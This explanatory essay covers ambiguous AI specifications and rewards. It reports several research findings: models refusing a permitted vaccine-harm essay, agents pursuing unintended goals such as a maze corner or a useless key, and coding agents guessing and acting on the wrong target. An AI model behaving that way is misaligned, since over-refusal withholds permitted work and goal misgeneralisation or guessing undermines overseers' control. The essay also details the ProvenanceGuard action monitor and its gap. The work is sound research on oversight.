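A specification is the set of written rules, instructions, tests or rewards meant to define what a model should do. Like a single request, it can have more than one reading, but it governs thousands of actions. Developers usually check it by testing whether the model does what they want, but two readings can produce the same behavior on every test.

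### A rule that passes its tests

Suppose a company tells a model to "approve travel claims and training claims under 500 euros", and to refuse everything else. The limit may cover both kinds of claim. It may also cover only training claims, in which case the model should approve every travel claim. The developer runs four tests before putting the model to work:

| Case | Limit covers both | Limit covers training only |
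|---|---|---|
| Test: training, 300 euros | approve | approve |
| Test: training, 900 euros | refuse | refuse |
| Test: travel, 120 euros | approve | approve |
| Test: office chair, 50 euros | refuse | refuse |
| In use: travel, 2,400 euros | refuse | approve |

The tests leave out travel claims above 500 euros, the only cases where the readings differ. This gap is easy to miss because the tests include both kinds of claim, an unrelated purchase, and amounts on both sides of the limit. The company might process cheap trips for months before an expensive one came in, and each correct decision would look like more evidence that the model had understood the rule.

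Adding random tests is an inefficient way to find the problem, since a developer who has noticed both readings needs only one test, on a case where the readings differ. If the readings differ on a share d of all cases, the probability that n random tests include none of those cases is (1 − d)^n. With one such claim in every hundred, 100 random tests would include none 37% of the time.

### Looking for weak points in a company's specification

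AI companies have this problem on a much larger scale, because their specifications cover almost anything a user might ask. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for weak points in specifications by finding requests on which models disagree. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had three models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also added versions in which the user leaned towards one value, bringing the total to more than 410,000 requests.

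Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used these scales to score the answers. They measured disagreement as

D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation across models. They counted a value of at least 1.5 as high. If six models scored 1 and six scored 4, for example, D would be exactly 1.5.

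The researchers then compared disagreement with violations of OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one that was public at the time. Three judge models voted on whether answers from the five OpenAI models complied. All five answers failed in 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the least. Zhang and colleagues argue that when five quite different answers all fail, the specification is probably at fault. But at least one answer passed in about 90% of the high-disagreement requests. Disagreement is therefore more useful for choosing which cases developers should read first than for diagnosing what is wrong.

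After reading such cases, the researchers distinguished two kinds of problem. In a contradiction, no answer satisfies every principle. For example, the specification requires models to assume that users have good intentions, which favours answering a risky question that may come from a legitimate researcher, but its safety rules favour refusing. In interpretive ambiguity, a single principle supports several defensible answers. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model's answer stressed fairness and another's stressed the market, although the specification required both models to be objective.

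Developers can resolve a contradiction between principles by ranking them, but an ambiguous principle needs a definition or an example. Only ambiguity involves competing readings, because two principles can contradict each other even when a model reads each in just one way.

The judges also applied the specification inconsistently. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied a detailed outline that omitted both. o3 found no false statements and passed the response, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it, treating the omission itself as a breach of factual accuracy.

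Searching for disagreement also misses problems when the models agree. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification required them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

### What disagreement reveals about one model

If one model approves the 2,400-euro trip and another refuses it, they may have read the rule differently, or one may be more likely to approve requests in general. Disagreement between models suggests that the rule may be unclear, but it doesn't show which reading either model used.

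*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) came closer by comparing each model's verdicts with and without instructions on how to interpret the rules. Five open models judged whether responses complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The researchers then told each model to interpret the rules narrowly, by their text, or broadly, by their purpose. They kept only the cases where these instructions led to opposite verdicts and checked which verdict the model gave without either instruction. All five models leaned towards the broad interpretation on average, though most leaned the other way on a few rules, including one about avoiding toxicity and racism.

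These are separating cases like the expensive trip, and they make a model's default verdicts more informative. However, a default verdict had to match one of two opposite verdicts, even if neither interpretation had produced it, so consistently matching one interpretation over many cases is better evidence than a single match.

### One task in two formal languages

A model that nearly always gives the same answer may still be able to produce another reading in a different format. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example involving formal specifications, which are logical formulas that define the acceptable outputs for each input so that software can check a program against them. A common way to choose a specification is to have a model write many formulas, group those that a solver proves equivalent, and accept the largest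 group. This method fails if the model keeps making the same mistake.

The researchers instead cut the sampled formulas into fragments and built two small languages from them for each task. Both languages can express all the sampled formulas, but each divides the formulas differently, so the model can't translate between them by swapping symbols. The model writes the specification in each language, and the researchers accept it only if a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent.

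The HumanEval/154 task is to check whether a second word or any of its rotations appears inside a first word. It doesn't specify the result when the second word is empty. "True" is reasonable because an empty string counts as part of every string, but so is "False", because a program that tries each rotation in turn would have none to try.

In ordinary logic, Qwen3.6-Flash produced 22 valid formulas. The largest group, of 13, required "true", and a group of two required "false". Voting would have accepted "true" and hidden the alternative. In one of the new languages, 8 of 10 formulas were in the "false" group, while in the other all 10 were in the "true" group. The model looked sure of its answer in each language, and only comparing the languages showed that it was choosing between two readings.

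The experiment doesn't show that the model held both readings in any one run. The fragments in one language may also have made the model more likely to write "false" without changing how it understood the task. This is a single example, which the researchers noticed while inspecting results by hand. They point out that the method can reveal plausible alternatives but can't determine which one the user meant.

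When used to check specifications, the method raised the proportion of accepted formulas that were correct by 12.0% on one set of tasks and 42.9% on a harder set, compared with the best alternative. It used about 1.4 times as many tokens as voting. It accepted some wrong formulas because both languages came from the same samples and could inherit the same mistake. Such cases made up 38.9% of its 216 failures.

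### Goals that coincide during training

Rewards can be ambiguous in the same way as written rules. If a developer trained a model on the four test claims, both readings of the limit would earn full reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. It proves that training under these conditions can result in goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal nobody intended.

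*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of the internals of such an agent. The agent was a network with 3.5 million parameters, not a language model, and it took an image of a maze as input and chose a move. Its developers had trained it to reach a piece of cheese, which they always placed in the five-by-five area at the top right, so heading for the cheese and heading for the corner earned much the same reward.

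The researchers tested the network on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them and often headed for the corner in the rest. Their predictions of whether it would reach the cheese, based on three distances in each maze, were right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for the number of steps, so the network seemed to respond to cheese that looked close.

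About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 grids of activations tracked the position of the cheese. Copying these 11 grids from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of mazes. When the other maze had its cheese in the same place, copying changed the move in only 11%. The grids therefore affected the route mainly by tracking where the cheese was. Raising one of the 32,768 activations at this layer often drew the network to the corresponding part of the maze. But moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all 11 grids, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

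The researchers also derived two steering directions. The cheese direction was the difference between activations with and without cheese in the maze. The corner direction came from extending the maze so that its top-right end was higher up. Adding and subtracting these directions had uneven effects:

| Edit | Effect at the fork |
|---|---|
| subtract the cheese direction | much less likely to head for the cheese |
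| add the cheese direction | no change |
| add the corner direction | more likely to head for the corner |
| subtract the corner direction | no less likely to head for the corner |

Removing the cheese direction changed the route, which is good evidence that the cheese had been driving it. The evidence about the corner is weaker, because adding the corner direction strengthened the pull toward the corner but subtracting it didn't weaken that pull. The researchers may have found a way to produce corner-seeking without finding its usual cause.

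During training, the network had apparently learned to pursue both goals, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it followed.

### Goals in a language model agent

Later work has looked for goals in language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through small grids, written out as text, to reach a goal square. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key.

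The researchers suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. Collecting the key and reaching the exit usually go together in such games, as the cheese and the corner did in the mazes. In another version with two equally short routes, the agent took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. This is evidence of a bias only if the agent took the same route less often without the key.

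Probes could decode the goal's position with an average error of less than two squares, even on the largest grids. The researchers found that 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been correct on the decoded map, so the agent may have been pursuing the right goal with an inaccurate picture of the grid. However, several moves are often equally good, so some wrong moves would be correct by chance even on an unrelated map. Overall, the real grid accounted for more of the agent's moves than the decoded map did.

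The researchers also patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Patching one layer at a time, at positions like those where the probes had worked, didn't change the agent's moves. Patching every layer at once did, but only at the tokens describing the grid or at the last token before the move. Neither success is very informative, because replacing every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as showing the model another grid, and replacing every layer at the last token almost replaces its answer. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the causal link between the decoded information and the agent's behaviour is still an open question.

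### Finding a case that separates the readings

Developers can look for separating cases during training as well as in tests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes training levels where an intended goal and an unintended one call for different behaviour from levels where they don't. Agents that failed at the intended goal in the separating levels often did well at the unintended one, though the researchers had never rewarded it, so the agents were capable but pursuing the wrong goal.

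The paper's remedy uses regret, which is the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent gets. Suppose one level in a thousand separates the cheese from the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses only 0.1% of its average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But its regret in that level is as large as possible, so training that minimises the worst regret would concentrate there. The remedy can't help if the available levels never separate the two goals.

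For written requests, someone has to think of the alternative readings first. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this for programming tasks. A model lists questions that the request leaves open, with two plausible answers to each. For the expense rule, one question might be whether the limit covers travel. The model then writes three programs for each answer, and the method runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. It keeps the question if, on some input, at least two of the three programs for each answer give the same output, and that output differs between the two answers.

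Requiring agreement within each group helps to rule out bugs. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, asks questions whenever programs written from the same request behave differently, even if the difference comes from a bug. Averaged over four models, 45% of CONTRA's questions matched ones that the benchmark listed as necessary, compared with 17% of ClarifyGPT's. CONTRA also found more of the necessary questions, 38% against 28%.

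More than half of CONTRA's questions were still unnecessary by this standard, and it missed most of the necessary ones. Running the programs can itself cause misses. If no input was a travel claim above 500 euros, for example, the method would discard the question about the limit. Fang and colleagues warn that failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two answers are equivalent. With GPT-5-mini, skipping the program runs raised the share of necessary questions found from 34.6% to 38.9%, but more of the questions asked were then unnecessary.

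### Asking before acting

Agents don't reliably ask about gaps in their instructions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each attempted 100 sessions of underspecified office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 had already taken 43% of its actions when it asked, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had taken 50%, so a question could easily come too late to prevent harm. All three are older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

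Higher stakes don't seem to make agents much more careful. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent configurations on 69 families of tasks based on real incidents in running software systems. The researchers varied how clearly the instructions identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do, while keeping the safe action the same. Unclear targets accounted for most actions against the wrong target, while cues about the scale of the damage had only a weak effect.

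Asking can help a great deal when agents do it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, adapted 100 freelance software jobs, each of which had paid at least 4,000 dollars. An agent questioned a simulated client and then built the software without further help. The table gives the share of jobs that passed every test:

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
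| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that asked questions, passing 67% of the jobs. These figures probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use, because the instructions told the agents to ask about critical details and a second model checked the client's replies for accuracy. Real users can't always answer, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that unnecessary questions waste their effort and can fill the model's context with irrelevant information.

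An overseer could also have the agent state its understanding before it acts. To test how well such statements predict what the agent builds, Li and colleagues continued each conversation with the client in two separate runs. In one, the agent built the software, and in the other it answered questions about 512 requirements. When an answer was correct, the code met that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. When it was wrong, the code still met the requirement 34% to 68% of the time.

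A stated reading is therefore useful evidence of what an agent will do, but not proof. For 6.1% to 7.8% of requirements, the agent gave a correct answer but its code failed. Some of these failures may be ordinary bugs, and others could occur because the agent answered and coded in separate runs and read the requirement differently in each. An assumption that the agent writes in the same run, before acting, might be a better guide because it can influence the action. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the written conclusion that a system was real influenced what the agent did.

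### Tracing an action back to the request

She and her colleagues built ProvenanceGuard, which checks an agent's actions without relying on the agent to ask the user for clarification. Before any action that would change something outside the model, it looks for support in the request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier steps. It checks whether the tool suits the task and whether values such as names and amounts come from this evidence. It then checks whether the evidence would support a different action equally well. If so, it blocks the action, and the agent can ask the user what to do.

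For the 2,400-euro trip, the rule supports both approving and refusing, so the guard should stop the agent from doing either. The model that looks for alternatives doesn't receive the proposed action, so it is less likely to simply justify that action.

The researchers compared the guard with a single prompt asking a model whether the action was misaligned. They averaged the results over 11 models:

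| Result | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Missed misaligned runs, mostly underspecified requests (148) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Missed misaligned runs, office tasks (62) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Interrupted correct runs, same source as the 148 (34) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Interrupted successful runs, office tasks (326) | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The guard did best on underspecified requests, where it missed almost nothing. It may also have interrupted more correct runs there, but 34 runs are too few to tell. It made an average of 3.6 model calls per case, which cost about 1.1 cents with four commercial models, compared with 0.3 cents for the single prompt. The delay was 2.9 seconds with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on the researchers' own hardware.

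The guard's main weakness is that it takes the current subtask from the agent's own plan. If the plan is to "approve all travel claims", approving the expensive trip may be the only action that fits, and the guard could let it through even though the mistake is in the plan. She and her colleagues acknowledge this problem and considered having the guard work out its own plan, but that would add delay and could introduce a different misreading. The guard also doesn't check text the agent writes, such as the body of an email.

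Even when the guard works perfectly, it shows only that the request supports an action. It would approve the 120-euro trip whichever reading the agent had used.

### Rewriting the rule

Once the company has noticed the problem, it can rewrite its rule as "approve travel claims under 500 euros and training claims under 500 euros". He and colleagues tried to automate such repairs for five rules that had produced a lot of disagreement. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under each wording using 12 strategies of interpretation adapted from law. The researchers measured disagreement among the 12 verdicts by their entropy:

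H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of verdicts of each kind. H is 0 if all the verdicts agree, 0.41 if they split 11 to 1, and 1 if they split evenly. On 5,000 new conversations, the best rewrites reduced the average from between 0.27 and 0.41 to less than 0.10 for every rule.

Some of this consistency may come from making the rules less demanding. One rule originally required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the rewrite required only that it not "promote or condone" them. A reply containing a pasta recipe clearly satisfies the new wording, but it is unclear whether it satisfies the old. A neutral reply to someone who praises torture might satisfy the new wording but violate the old. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning.

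In one version of the method, the researchers limited such changes by penalising rewrites that altered many characters. This is a crude safeguard, since deleting "not" can reverse a rule while changing only a few characters. They also acknowledge that consistent verdicts don't guarantee that a rule matches what its author intended. For example, "Approve all travel claims, and training claims under 500 euros" would be a clear rewrite of the expense rule, and every model might follow it in the same way, but only the company could confirm that it meant this.
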